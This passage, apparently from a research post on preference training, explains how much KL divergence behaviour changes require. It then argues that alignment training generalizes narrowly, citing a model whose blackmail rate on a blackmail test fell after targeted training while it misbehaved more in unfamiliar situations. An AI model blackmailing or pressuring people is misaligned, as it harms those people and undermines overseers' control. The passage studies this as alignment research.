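An asterisk marks an assumed starting rate. The coin-toss figures count only the words "heads" and "tails." The actual divergences were probably larger, since training also changes wording and other things, but every change in the table could be made with a divergence of at most 1 nat. That is less than the divergence stated for any of the published preference-training runs. A divergence of 6 or 10 nats is large enough for any of these changes, but it could also come from changes in style alone.

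A large change on one test may not spread to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. In contexts that the training doesn't affect, what the model learned earlier is likely to determine its behavior, even if the divergence on the training prompts is large.
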